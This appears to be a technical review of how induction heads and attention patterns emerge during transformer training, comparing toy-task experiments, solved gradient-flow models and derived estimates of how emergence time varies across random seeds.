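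$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j,k}\left(a^*_i b^*_j c^*_k - a_i b_j c_k\right)^2$$

The gradient for each vector contains the other two as factors. If all three start near zero, their gradients are small, and the loss stays on a plateau near the saddle at zero. As the vectors grow, each speeds up the growth of the others, and the loss drops suddenly. If b and c are clamped at their final values from the start, a approaches its target smoothly, with no plateau. A smooth curve under clamping therefore suggests that what the model still has to learn doesn't consist of several interdependent parts.

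| What the researchers supplied | What the model still had to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Long plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 sequences |
| Previous-token attention in one head | Everything else | Much the same |
| The whole first-layer step | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 sequences |
| Copying | The first-layer step and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 sequences |
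| The first-layer step and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth |
| The first-layer step and matching | Copying | Smooth |

(The paper calls these units iterations, but a standard run has only about 31,000 updates, so they must be sequences.)

Singh and colleagues conclude that three parts of the circuit must develop together: the first-layer step that passes on the previous token, the matching of queries to keys, and the copying of the label. Earlier work had mostly treated copying as easy. Adding images to the data slowed matching but not copying, while adding labels slowed copying but not matching. Both changes delayed the circuit as a whole.

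The second row of the table is surprising given *What Survives the Reset*, where transplanted previous-token heads gave a language model much of the donor's advantage. The results probably differ because a transplanted head brings its output weights as well as its attention pattern. A model given only the attention pattern must still learn to write the previous token into the vector and to read it in the next layer.

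These findings about the three parts held for all five sets of starting weights. The effects of the data held for most of them, but for some, the model learned as quickly with 15 labels as with 10.

### Parities and known attention patterns

Baherwani and colleagues used a task in which the right attention pattern is part of the definition. In their linear-map task, the model sees 16 random bits and must produce 16 more. Each output bit is the parity of three input bits: 1 if an odd number of the three are 1, and 0 otherwise. In symbols,

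$$y = Ax \bmod 2$$

where x is the input, y is the output, and A is a 16 × 16 grid with three ones in each row and zeros elsewhere. The grid stays the same throughout a run, so each row gives the three positions that matter for one output bit. The model had a single layer with eight heads.

On a parity task, a model that uses only two of the three relevant bits does no better than chance. Baherwani and colleagues found that the loss fell suddenly each time the model learned one row. In the run they examined closely, two heads jointly narrowed their attention to the right positions for one row between training steps 2,500 and 3,000.

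Different seeds learned the rows in different orders and at different times. This shows that timing can vary even within a very simple task, but the task's design makes such variation more likely. Every row has three ones, so no row is much easier than the others, and small differences between seeds can decide the order. Baherwani and colleagues also drew a grid for each training run, so the task may have differed between seeds, as well as the weights.

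They then supplied the pattern using a method from *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025), adding a multiple of A to every head's attention scores before the model turned those scores into weights. This removed the plateaus. With eight ones per row instead of three, an ordinary model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, while a model with the added bias finished in under 1,000. The model therefore learns to compute a parity quickly once it attends to the right bits, and spends nearly all of its training time finding them. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* leaves open why attention takes so long to learn on such tasks.

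The number of candidate patterns may partly explain why some tasks are harder to learn. There are 560 ways to choose three positions out of 16, but 12,870 ways to choose eight. In the experiments, 16-bit tasks were hardest when each row used about half the bits. With 32 bits, models learned almost nothing in 10,000 steps unless each row used only one bit or all of them.

A second task used cellular automata, in which each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. The model had to infer from the sequence which of 256 rules applied. Longer states produced longer plateaus, even though the attention pattern is simple: the relevant cells are always the three nearby ones in the previous state. With 512 cells, no model made progress in 10,000 steps. With the attention bias, however, the plateau lasted about 100 steps at every length. Baherwani and colleagues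 kept the number of tokens per batch fixed, so longer states meant fewer sequences in each update, which could explain part of the slowdown.

### More heads, earlier learning

Models with more heads learned both tasks better. Baherwani and colleagues also held the total width at 128 and divided it among different numbers of heads. A model with 128 heads of dimension 1 still learned the linear map quickly, but heads that small slowed learning on the cellular automata, probably because each could hold too little information about the rule.

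They suggest that each head learns the pattern independently. The model's timing would then depend on the first head to learn it, as may also happen with previous-token heads in Pythia. Suppose the time a single head needs varies by 50% (its logarithm is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5). With eight independent heads, the typical time falls to about half that of a single head, and the spread between runs falls to about 30%. With 100 heads, the typical time is 29% that of a single head and the spread is 21%. Larger models, which have more heads, would then learn the pattern earlier and with less variation between runs.

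*Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023) offers some support from simpler networks without attention. The researchers took the five most important neurons from a trained network of 100, reset them to their starting weights, and trained them alone. These five learned a parity task quickly, whereas most random groups of five did not, so some neurons evidently had better starting weights than others.

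Results from Singh and colleagues suggest that training several heads together also speeds up learning. All eight second-layer heads became induction heads to some degree. The strongest, Head 3, reached 98% accuracy alone, and so did the other seven together. When they trained the model with only one second-layer head active, every head could solve the task, but each learned it later than the full model did. Head 3 learned fastest when trained alone and, as one would expect in a race, formed first in the full model.

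But adding any one of the other heads to Head 3 made learning almost as fast as with all eight. If the heads learned independently, adding a slower one would make no difference. Head 1 also formed second in the full model, despite being the third slowest on its own. One possible reason is that several induction heads can use the same previous-token head, so progress in one strengthens the signal for the others.

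There may also be a limit to how early even a lucky head can succeed. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) ran a million trials on parity tasks in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*. Some runs finished very late, but none finished far ahead of the median. This rules out blind search, which would occasionally succeed almost at once. It also means that extra heads would help less and less as the model's learning time approached the limit.

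Model size also includes depth, and the effect of depth depended on the task. On the linear map, models with eight or twelve layers failed to learn within 10,000 steps, while a single-layer model succeeded. On the cellular automata with many rules, extra layers helped. Small and large language models differ in both depth and head count, so the two effects could partly cancel when the models are compared.

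Which heads form the induction circuit can depend on the starting weights in ways that are hard to predict. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) trained three-layer models with one head per layer, where any two of the three heads could form an induction circuit. They varied two starting values and found some sharp boundaries between the values that led to different circuits. Large starting values in a circuit's own parts did not guarantee that it would form. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 also seemed to need a large starting value in part of the circuit in layers 2 and 3, possibly because the circuit in layers 2 and 3 suppressed the one in layers 1 and 3.

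### Two peaks in final performance

Zhao and colleagues used far more seeds and measured performance at the end of training. In one task, models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit addition. In another, they learned to count through sequences of up to 30 numbers and were tested on sequences of up to 60. The researchers trained 200 seeds at each model size for addition and 250 for counting. At many sizes, the scores formed two clusters, with some runs handling the longer problems well and others mostly failing.

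These clusters can make gradual improvement look sudden. Suppose successful runs score 100% and failures score 0%, and the chance of success at four increasing model sizes is 15%, 40%, 65% and 90%. The average over many seeds rises steadily, by 25 points per size. A researcher who trains one model per size gets only scores of 0% or 100%, and may well see a single jump from one to the other. The most common score also jumps from 0% to 100% between the second and third sizes. Zhao and colleagues found this pattern on addition, where the most common accuracy rose abruptly with size while the average and the share of successful runs changed more smoothly.

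Some changes were abrupt. On the counting task, one-layer models failed on longer sequences regardless of width. On addition, successful runs appeared suddenly once models had three layers or two heads per layer. A model may therefore need a minimum size to succeed at all, after which its odds improve steadily.

All-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain the clusters either. For each answer, Zhao and colleagues also recorded the highest loss on any single token, which can change smoothly. The runs still fell into two groups by this measure.

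One experiment used the language model Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, giving its last attention layer and output layer new random weights. Training then continued on news articles mixed with multiple-choice questions, with 80 seeds for each mixture. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, most runs scored near zero because they didn't answer in the required format. At 10%, some runs scored near zero and the others scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. Above 20%, every run scored around 25% or higher.

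This extends the two-peaked pattern beyond toy tasks, but the experiment measures how models relearn an answer format when most of the network is already trained, so it provides little evidence about when a circuit first forms. At 10% questions, the 1.5-billion-parameter model stayed out of the low cluster, but Zhao and colleagues gave it five passes through the data and the smaller model only two, which weakens the evidence that size made the difference.

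Another experiment trained models from scratch to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The training examples were consistent with both moving the first auxiliary verb and moving the main one. On sentences where these rules give different answers, the scores of three-layer models clustered around 70%. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule. There is no reason to assume that more training would correct this.

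### Late runs and a fixed budget

Two peaks can also come from timing alone. If an ability appears quickly once it starts to appear, and training stops while some seeds are still waiting, nearly every run will have either succeeded or not begun. Let F(t) be the share of seeds in which the ability has begun to emerge by step t. If training ends at step τ and the transition takes w steps, the share of runs caught partway is

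$$F(\tau) - F(\tau - w)$$

which is tiny when w is short compared with the spread between seeds. Suppose the median emergence time is 100,000 steps, the spread is 50%, and the transition takes 2,000 steps. At step 143,000, where Pythia's training ends, about three-quarters of the runs have succeeded, about a quarter haven't begun, and fewer than 1% are in between.

The table shows how the success rate changes if the median emergence time halves with each increase in model size. The values are invented, and the emergence times are log-normally distributed.

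| Median emergence time (steps) | Emerged by step 143,000, spread of 50% | Emerged by step 143,000, spread of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | 2% | 0% |
| 200,000 | 25% | under 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 76% | over 99.9% |
| 50,000 | 98% | 100% |

If larger models learn a task steadily sooner, the share of seeds that succeed by the end of training rises gradually with model size when emergence times vary widely across seeds, and abruptly when they vary little. When some seeds of one size succeed and others fail, as happened with the small Pythia models on string copying, either their emergence times vary widely or some runs would never succeed, however long they trained.

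Leaving out failed runs hides part of the effect of model size, as it does for string copying in Pythia. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, show that the median among successful runs is the time by which F reaches half of F(τ). In the example with a 50% spread, this median is about 113,000 steps for the model whose true median is 200,000 and about 49,000 for the one whose true median is 50,000, so a fourfold difference appears to be little more than twofold.

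Ravulapalli and Chadha also trained small transformers to remember which value belonged to which name. Across 24 seeds, success rates varied nine times as much as they would have if every run had the same chance of succeeding. Some seeds therefore seem to be consistently more likely to succeed than others.

Unfinished training probably doesn't explain the addition and counting results. Zhao and colleagues trained those models until they converged on the training data, so the failed runs had learned the shorter problems in a way that didn't extend to longer ones. The failed runs might still have generalised later, since performance on new kinds of problem can improve after the training loss has settled. Training them for longer would test this.

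*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) gives the clearest case of two peaks in the time at which induction heads themselves form. The models predicted sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. A model could memorise the chains or use an induction head to estimate the transition probabilities from the sequence. Models trained on few chains went on to memorise them, while those trained on many formed induction heads. At 94 chains, near the boundary between these outcomes, each of 64 seeds either formed an induction head early or had not formed one after 50,000 steps.

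This pattern suggests competition between circuits. The circuit that develops faster early in training accounts for more of the prediction, which weakens the training signal for the other. If the budget had only cut off slower runs, successes should have continued until the end. In the earlier example with a median of 100,000 steps, about 7% of seeds would succeed in the last tenth of training. Gibson and colleagues also slowed the learning of previous-token attention and found that models needed about twice as many chains before they formed induction heads.

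The strategy a model learns first may not last. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a task in which models first learn from the context and later replace that strategy with another.

### How far the results apply to pretraining

The result most likely to carry over is that learning the right attention pattern is the bottleneck. Supplying that pattern removed the plateau in the synthetic tasks, and patching attention maps into earlier Pythia checkpoints recovered most of the missing ability. The synthetic result is stronger evidence because the models still had to learn everything else during training.

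The bottleneck may behave differently in language. In the linear map, the right positions to attend to are the same in every sequence, whereas an induction head's target depends on which tokens match. Baherwani and colleagues warn that such content-dependent patterns may have qualitatively different properties. Their results may apply better to previous-token heads, which also attend by position.

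Results about context length can transfer poorly from synthetic tasks to language models. Longer states delayed learning in the cellular automata. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found that the delay grows with the square of context length even for content-based induction heads in a minimal task. But in the language models that Aoyama and colleagues trained, the climb generally started after fewer updates when contexts were longer, probably because each update contained more text.

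The size of the spread between seeds is also unlikely to carry over to models trained on ordinary text. The rows of the linear map are about equally hard to learn, and the Markov-chain models differed most between seeds where two strategies were closely matched. In ordinary text, some patterns are far more common than others, which should make the order of learning more regular. The rough figure of 10% from the language-model seed test is consistent with this.

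Singh and colleagues found little or no difference when they changed the order of the training data, which suggests that starting weights mattered more. Their models saw each sequence about 13 times in a standard run, so reordering could have only a limited effect on what the models learned from. Barak and colleagues found a similar result on parity tasks, where they used fresh examples at every step. Learning times depended heavily on the starting weights and varied little between runs that shared them. Repeated data therefore can't fully explain why order mattered so little, but each experiment used a single narrow task. In pretraining, a new seed can also change how much useful repetition appears in the first few thousand batches.

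## What a deterministic model of training predicts

In the parity and image-label experiments, starting weights affected timing more than data order did, and in gradient flow a seed can change only the starting weights. Several theorists have solved attention models simple enough to give a formula for the timing. Each formula gives one typical time for a given scale of starting weights. Predicting the spread between seeds requires working out how that time varies when the starting weights are random.

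### A model with no plateau

Some attention models forget their starting weights. Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, study a single attention head without the softmax, the step that turns attention scores into weights that sum to one. Each prompt contains example pairs (x, y), where y is a linear function of x that changes from prompt to prompt. The model must predict y for one more x. Bai and Huang merge the key and query matrices into one trainable matrix and hold the value matrix fixed. The model's output is then proportional to its trainable weights σ, and the flow has an exact solution:

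$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt} = -A\sigma + b, \qquad \sigma(t) = e^{-At}\sigma(0) + \left(I - e^{-At}\right)A^{-1}b$$

Here A and b depend only on the training data and the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. If two runs use the same data, the difference between their weights at time t is e^(−At) times the difference at the start, so the runs grow steadily more alike. These dynamics have no saddle or plateau where a small initial difference could cause a long delay.

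A plateau appears when the output depends on a product of trainable parts that all start small, as in Singh and colleagues' toy problem with three vectors.

### A formula for emergence time

*The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) solves a model with two such parts. The input is a sequence of T tokens, each a list of d random numbers, and the target is a fixed linear map of the last token. The model has to learn this map and learn to attend to the last token. It has one trainable attention score per position, which doesn't depend on the tokens' content.

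At the start, the learned map is zero and every token gets attention 1/T. The attention scores receive no training signal while the map is zero, and the map learns slowly because the relevant token makes up only a small part of what it sees. Two numbers describe the whole process: w, the progress of the map, and Δa, the last token's lead in attention score. Near the start they follow

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{1 + \Delta a}{\sqrt{d}\,T}, \qquad \frac{d\Delta a}{dt} = \frac{w}{\sqrt{d}\,T}$$

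Each number speeds up the other, so both soon grow exponentially at a rate of 1/(√d T). The time for the loss to fall by a fraction f is approximately

$$t_f = \frac{\sqrt{d}\,T}{2}\,\ln\left(2f\sqrt{d}\,T\right)$$

The paper's appendix derives this version of the formula. The main text omits the 2 inside the logarithm, which makes the time about 8% shorter for 512 tokens of 64 numbers each and f = 0.8. In simulations of the flow, the plateau's length grew almost exactly in proportion to T and to the square root of d, as the formula suggests.

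Because the model always starts from the same point, the formula predicts one emergence time and no spread. Zucchet and colleagues also trained the toy model by stochastic gradient descent (SGD, which follows the gradient on one batch at a time) from five seeds, each of which changed the starting map, the target map and the data. The solved equations still described the runs well.

A rough calculation shows why the random starting map matters so little here. The constant 1 in the first equation increases w from the beginning, which has the same effect as a head start of size 1. With d = 256, as in this test, a random starting map changes w by only about 1/16, which changes the emergence time by 1 to 2% with 256 tokens and f = 0.8. Random starts can cause large delays only when nothing else moves the model off the plateau.

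### From flow time to training steps

Zucchet and colleagues then trained real transformers on a harder version of the task, in which the relevant token could appear anywhere and carried a mark. They measured the plateau as the number of steps until the loss fell to a fifth of its initial value. For a transformer with one layer and one head, the fitted laws were

$$\text{Adam: } 1.45\,d^{1.31}\,T^{0.57} \qquad\qquad \text{SGD: } 6.42\,d^{1.44}\,T^{1.07}$$

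Adam is an optimizer that adjusts the step size separately for each weight, and researchers normally train language models with it or a close relative. With 64 tokens of 16 numbers each, these laws give a plateau of about 590 steps under Adam and 30,000 under SGD. Doubling the number of tokens multiplies its length by about 1.5 under Adam and 2.1 under SGD.

SGD is closer to gradient flow than Adam is, and its exponent for T is near the theoretical value of 1, but its exponent for d is almost three times the theoretical 0.5. The exponents also depend on details of the task. Under Adam, the exponent for T fell from 0.58 to 0.29 when the relevant token stayed in one place. Gradient flow therefore correctly predicts that longer sequences and larger tokens delay emergence, but it can't predict by how many steps in a real training run.

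The gap is wider for an induction circuit. Zucchet and colleagues trained four-layer transformers to recall which token followed a given token earlier in the prompt. The time to reach 5% accuracy grew as the number of token pairs to the power 2.25, so doubling the pairs made emergence take almost five times as long. Attention to the relevant tokens sharpened in two layers at the same time. The researchers suspect the exponent is high because the model must learn two attention patterns jointly, but they did not test this.

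### Waiting at saddles

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, used the same regression task as Bai and Huang but also trained the value weights and gave the model several heads. They drew the starting weights at random, with an overall scale w_init. The delay before in-context learning appears depends on whether each head has one merged key–query matrix or separate key and query matrices, as in a real transformer.

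With merged matrices, each head's output is a product of two trainable parts. Zero is a saddle, and the model stays near it for a time of about

$$t \approx \frac{\tau}{\lVert\Lambda^2\rVert}\,\ln\frac{1}{w_{\text{init}}}$$

where τ sets the unit of time and Λ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. The loss then drops once. The key–query matrices of all the heads become proportional to one another, so the heads leave the saddle together.

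With separate matrices, there are three parts to each product: value, key and query. The loss falls in a series of drops with plateaus between them. In the simplest version, one head grows at each drop and learns one direction in which the inputs vary, beginning with the direction of greatest variance. If ρ is the variance along that direction and v is the head's value weight, then early in the plateau

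$$\tau\frac{dv}{dt} \approx \rho^2 v^2$$

The wait is therefore about τ/(ρ²v(0)), so halving the starting weight doubles it. In the merged model, halving w_init only adds a fixed amount to the wait. Zhang and colleagues plotted six random starts for each version. They found the same contrast between one drop and several when they restored the softmax.

Unequal variances also make the drops occur in a consistent order. By contrast, Baherwani and colleagues used a linear map whose rows were equally hard to learn, and different seeds learned them in different orders.

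These results depend on small starting weights. The flow in the merged model preserves the difference between the squared sizes of the two parts, so a run that starts with one large part keeps it large and never comes close to the saddle at zero. *Dynamical Behaviors of the Gradient Flows for In-Context Learning* (Lu, Lu and Nowicki, 2024) works out such conserved quantities and the saddle points for every possible start, while earlier analyses covered only restricted ones. Zhang and colleagues found in simulations that larger starting weights shortened every plateau, and that the loss fell smoothly from the beginning with the largest weights. They note that practical starting weights often lie between these extremes.

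Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning*, solved a model with the softmax in place. It learns several regression tasks at once, and one head ends up handling each. The time at which a task emerges is proportional to

$$\frac{\sqrt{d_e}\,\varphi}{s\,L\,\omega_0}$$

where d_e is the embedding dimension, φ grows with the noise in the examples, s is the strength of the task's signal, L is the number of examples in the prompt, and ω₀ is the starting strength of the match between keys and queries. The wait is again inversely proportional to the starting size. While ω is small, the head's output weight quickly settles at a value proportional to ω, and ω grows at a rate proportional to the product of the two. It therefore grows as ω², like v in the model with separate keys and queries.

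Chen, Sheen and colleagues fix the initialization instead of drawing it at random. All heads begin with the same ω₀ but different output weights. The head with the largest output weight for a task takes on that task, provided its lead over the others is big enough. The formula for the time doesn't include the output weights, so a seed that changed only these weights could move a task to another head and leave its timing almost unchanged. Pythia's previous-token heads show a similar pattern, appearing at about the same stage in every seed but often in different layers.

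This model also predicts that longer prompts lead to earlier emergence, whereas Zucchet and colleagues predict a delay. The predictions differ because each additional token pair in the regression prompt is a useful example, while each additional token in the toy task is a distraction. Gradient flow alone therefore does not determine whether longer contexts speed up or delay emergence.

*Focus and Dilution* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model closer to a language model, a one-layer transformer with trainable embeddings that predicts a Markov chain. Every weight is drawn from a normal distribution with a small standard deviation ε. The first saddle is at zero, where attention barely changes because its gradient vanishes faster than that of the other weights. After a time of order log(1/ε), the embeddings and output weights grow, and the model learns how common each token is. It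 then approaches a second saddle, where only the attention weights can grow. They grow exponentially, and after another period of order log(1/ε) the head focuses on the most common token. Later changes in the embeddings weaken this focus. The same stages appeared in experiments on two collections of English text. A single layer can't form the usual induction circuit, so these times apply to simpler attention patterns.

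| Solved model | Starting weights | Time to emergence |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and Huang | Any | No plateau |
| Zucchet and colleagues | Fixed at zero | About (√d T/2) ln(2f√d T) |
| Zhang and colleagues, merged key and query | Random and small | Proportional to ln(1/w_init) |
| Zhang and colleagues, separate key and query | Random and small | Inversely proportional to the starting weight, for each drop |
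| Chen, Sheen and colleagues | Prescribed and small | Inversely proportional to ω₀ |
| *Focus and Dilution* | Random and small | Of order log(1/ε) at each saddle |

### The spread from random starts

None of these results gives the distribution of emergence times over seeds, but we can derive it from the growth equations if we assume a distribution for the starting weights. The calculations below are illustrations and don't come from the papers.

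Take a simple saddle with one direction of escape, and let a be the model's distance from the saddle along it. Then

$$\frac{da}{dt} = \lambda a, \qquad a(0) = \varepsilon|z|, \qquad t = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\delta}{\varepsilon|z|}$$

where λ is the growth rate, ε is the scale of the starting weights, z is a standard normal random number that differs between seeds, and δ is the distance at which the ability becomes visible. The sign of z doesn't matter if the two ways off the saddle are equivalent.

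The logarithm of |z| has a standard deviation of π/√8, or 1.11, so the emergence time has a standard deviation of 1.11/λ whatever the values of ε and δ. Its mean is (ln(δ/ε) + 0.64)/λ. If the distance has to grow a thousandfold (δ/ε = 1,000), the mean is 7.5/λ and the standard deviation across seeds is 15% of the mean. A smaller initial distance raises the mean without changing the standard deviation, so the relative spread shrinks, from 38% when δ/ε is 10 to 8% when δ/ε is a million.

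The spread is narrower if the model can leave the saddle in many directions with the same growth rate. The distance from the saddle is then the length of a vector with many random components, and large and small components mostly average out. For k directions, the standard deviation of the time is roughly 1/(λ√(2k)). With 64 directions and δ/ε still at 1,000, it falls to 0.09/λ, or about 2% of the mean.

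Two of the solved models have this property. In the merged model, each head supplies one direction. With eight heads (the number in one of Zhang and colleagues' simulations) and a w_init of 1/1,000, the spread would be about 4%. In *Focus and Dilution*, each column of the query and key matrices supplies a direction at the second saddle, so a wider model should vary less between seeds.

### When the parts must grow together

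Now suppose that three parts of a circuit all start at the same small size and that each grows in proportion to the product of the other two. The toy problem from Singh and colleagues has this structure, as does a head with separate value, key and query weights. If a is the common size of the parts,

$$\frac{da}{dt} = ca^2, \qquad t = \frac{1}{c}\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon|z|} - \frac{1}{\delta}\right) \approx \frac{1}{c\,\varepsilon|z|}$$

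A start ten times smaller now makes the wait ten times longer. At a simple saddle it would add only 2.3/λ.

The distribution of times has a very long tail. For large t, the probability that a run is still waiting is about

$$P(\text{time} > t) \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{1}{c\,\varepsilon\,t}$$

Because this falls only as 1/t, the mean is infinite. The average over a set of seeds would depend mostly on the slowest run and would tend to rise with more seeds. The 90th percentile is 13 times the 10th, compared with 1.4 times at the simple saddle. About 5% of runs would take more than ten times the median time, so a fixed training budget could easily cut some of them off.

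The predicted waiting times depend heavily on the assumption that all three parts start at the same size. If their starting sizes are instead independently random, one tiny part causes little delay, because the other two soon make it grow. A very long wait then requires all three to start small. The tail of the waiting-time distribution falls as 1/t³, the mean is finite, and by a rough estimate the 90th percentile is four or five times the 10th.

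A circuit can also change from joint growth to the simple case. If one of the three parts is already in place, the other two grow exponentially. This happens in *Focus and Dilution*, where the embeddings and output weights grow before attention begins to move. In a language model, many useful components could similarly develop before the induction circuit. Its timing would then vary much less than if everything had to grow from zero at once.

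### More heads, less spread

If any of several heads can form the circuit, the model's emergence time is that of the fastest head. The values in the table are for independent heads with the same scale of starting weights and δ/ε = 1,000.

| Way off the plateau | Median time | 90th percentile divided by 10th |
|---|---|---|
| Simple saddle, one direction | 7.3/λ | 1.4 |
| Simple saddle, fastest of 16 heads | 6.2/λ | 1.1 |
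| Simple saddle, 64 directions shared | 4.8/λ | 1.05 |
| Parts growing together, one head | 1.48/(cε) | 13 |
| Parts growing together, fastest of 16 heads | 0.49/(cε) | 1.8 |
| Parts growing together, fastest of 384 heads | 0.32/(cε) | 1.3 |

Where the parts must grow together, having 16 heads instead of one cuts the ratio from 13 to 1.8 and the median time to a third. The fastest head avoids the long tail because the model would be very late only if all 16 heads started with small values. Going from 16 heads to 384, the number in Pythia 410M, shortens the median by only another third.

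The prediction that more heads make the circuit form sooner is less secure than the prediction that they reduce the spread. Zhang and colleagues scale down each head's starting weights as they add heads, to keep the total size constant. With 16 heads, each starts at a quarter of the size of a single head. In the joint-growth case, this makes every wait four times longer, which more than cancels the threefold speedup. The median would be about a third longer than with one head, but the ratio would still be 1.8.

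Experimental results also conflict on whether more heads speed up learning. Baherwani and colleagues found that more heads helped on both of their synthetic tasks. In Zucchet and colleagues' transformers, each doubling of the number of heads lengthened the plateau by about 12%, although they didn't tune the learning rate for each size. A deterministic account is therefore compatible with a weak overall effect of size on timing, as in Aoyama and colleagues' language models. It is also compatible with the 2 to 16% spread across seeds that they measured, if the model leaves a simple saddle. Timing would vary far more for a single head whose parts all had to grow together from the same small size.

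### Assumptions behind the spread

Gradient flow predicts no spread in timing between runs that share their starting weights. When the starting weights are random, it can predict a spread of 2% or a factor of 13, depending on the saddle and the number of heads. A difference in timing between seeds is therefore evidence against a deterministic account only if the runs start from the same weights.

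The calculations assume small starting weights. With larger ones, the model may never come close to the saddle, and the growth equations no longer describe the wait. It is also uncertain whether saddles control the timing in language models. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers have not yet fully established a link between head specialisation and saddle-to-saddle movement in realistic transformers.

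The heads in a real model aren't independent, either. Singh and colleagues saw induction heads cooperate, and this kind of cooperation makes the process more like a shared escape, which would narrow the spread in timing across seeds. But if every induction head depends on the same previous-token head, extra induction heads can't make up for a delay in forming that head.

These calculations also use the same growth rates λ and c for every seed, which assumes that the statistics of the training data don't vary between seeds. In practice, a new seed can change how much useful repetition the early batches contain. In Zucchet and colleagues' toy model, showing the relevant token twice in each sequence roughly halves the length of the plateau. If one seed's data lowered the growth rate by 5%, emergence would come about 5% later. Extra heads would not average this out, because they all learn from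 the same batches.

Flow time is roughly the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far, so it grows as the square of the step number during warm-up, while the learning rate rises linearly from zero. If the circuit forms during warm-up, the relative spread in steps is about half the relative spread in flow time. A 15% spread would become about 7%, and a ratio of 13 would become its square root, about 3.6. Pythia's circuit starts to form before warm-up ends, so its seeds could look more closely aligned in steps than they would at a constant learning rate.

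## Starting weights or noise along the way

An ordinary seed changes both the starting weights and the data order, so either could cause the differences in timing between seeds. Changing the data order changes the gradient noise, which can move a run away from a saddle or back towards it.

### Noise at a saddle

At a simple saddle, the distance a along the escape direction grows as da/dt = λa. Gradient noise adds a random push:

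$$da = \lambda a\,dt + s\,dW, \qquad a(t) = e^{\lambda t}\left(a(0) + \xi\right)$$

Here W is Brownian motion (the continuous version of a random walk) and s is the noise strength. The term ξ adds up the pushes so far, giving less weight to later ones because they have had less time to grow. It soon settles at a value that varies between runs with standard deviation s/√(2λ). The noise therefore has the same effect as moving the starting point by ξ.

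Suppose a typical run starts at distance ε, the ability becomes visible at 1,000ε, and ξ has a standard deviation of 0.1ε. In the typical run, the ability takes 6.9/λ to appear, and noise changes this by only about 0.1/λ. In a run that starts at 0.001ε, it would take 13.8/λ without noise, but with noise it has an even chance of appearing within 9.6/λ.

Noise speeds up emergence in runs that start very close to the saddle but delays it in others, so it doesn't narrow the spread between ordinary seeds. If a(0) is normally distributed, so is a(0) + ξ, and the emergence time still has a standard deviation of 1.11/λ. This spread could therefore look the same whether it came from the starting weights or from noise.

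Noise also makes timing depend on the batch size B and the learning rate η. In flow time (learning rate × steps), the noise strength s² is proportional to η/B. Where noise determines the escape, doubling the batch size lengthens the wait by 0.35/λ, about 5% of a typical wait of 7.5/λ.

Noise can also delay escape from a saddle. In the toy problem with three parts that must grow together, every batch's gradient shrinks to zero at the saddle, so the noise vanishes there too. If the noise has strength κa instead of s, a typical run grows at the rate λ − κ²/2. Smaller batches make the delay longer.

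### When SGD follows a deterministic path

*High-dimensional limit theorems for SGD* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2022) gives conditions under which stochastic gradient descent follows gradient flow in models with very many dimensions. Its theorem covers training with a constant learning rate and one new example per step. The theorem describes how a few summary numbers change during training, such as the overlap between the model's weights and the correct ones. It requires that the changes in these numbers depend only on the numbers themselves, and that the gradients and their noise stay within certain bounds.

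Under these conditions, the summary numbers follow gradient flow on the average loss if the learning rate shrinks fast enough as the dimension grows. If it shrinks at one critical rate, an extra term appears and the path can differ greatly from gradient flow. Near a saddle, the path at this critical rate can also stay random no matter how large the dimension is.

One of their examples shows how large the random part can be. The model looks for a hidden direction in noisy n × n matrices, with a learning rate of 1/n. Let x be its overlap with that direction multiplied by √n, and θ the strength of the signal. From a random start, x has a standard normal distribution and then follows

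$$dx = 4(\theta - 1)\,x\,dt + 2\sqrt{2}\,dW$$

In the formula for ξ, noise contributes a variance of 1/(θ − 1) and the starting weights contribute 1. The two are equal at θ = 2, and noise contributes five times as much at θ = 1.2. Below θ = 1, the model keeps returning to the saddle, although gradient flow would escape it.

Arnaboldi, Krzakala and colleagues (2023), in *Escaping mediocrity*, reach a conclusion more favourable to the deterministic account. They study a two-layer network that learns the square of one hidden direction in d-dimensional Gaussian data. Each example appears once, and the weights stay at a fixed length. With a single neuron and no noise in the labels, the time to remove a fraction T of the excess loss is

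$$t = \frac{1}{8(1 - 6\gamma)}\,\ln\left(\frac{Td}{\mu_0} + 1 - T\right)$$

where γ is the learning rate and μ₀ is d times the square of the starting overlap. The time is random only because μ₀ is. Noise enters through the factor 1 − 6γ, which slows every run equally. Arnaboldi and colleagues then added the remaining random term and simulated repeated runs from one starting point in 3,000 dimensions. The escape times barely changed. Only a run that starts with exactly zero overlap needs the random term to escape.

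This finding should depend on the learning rate. Applying the formula for ξ to their equations shows that the variance of the noise is 6γ/(1 − 6γ) times that of the starting overlap. This ratio is 6% at γ = 0.01 and 100% at γ = 1/12, the rate at which the network needs the fewest examples. Even at that rate, noise would shorten the average time to halve the excess loss by only about 8% in 3,000 dimensions. A deterministic formula can therefore predict the average escape time well even if it doesn't predict which runs escape first.

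In this model, extra width helps by at most a constant factor, which is about six if the labels have no noise and each width uses its best learning rate. Arnaboldi and colleagues also compare averaging over random starts before solving for the time with averaging afterward. The two averages agree in wide networks, as expected if differences between starts average out.

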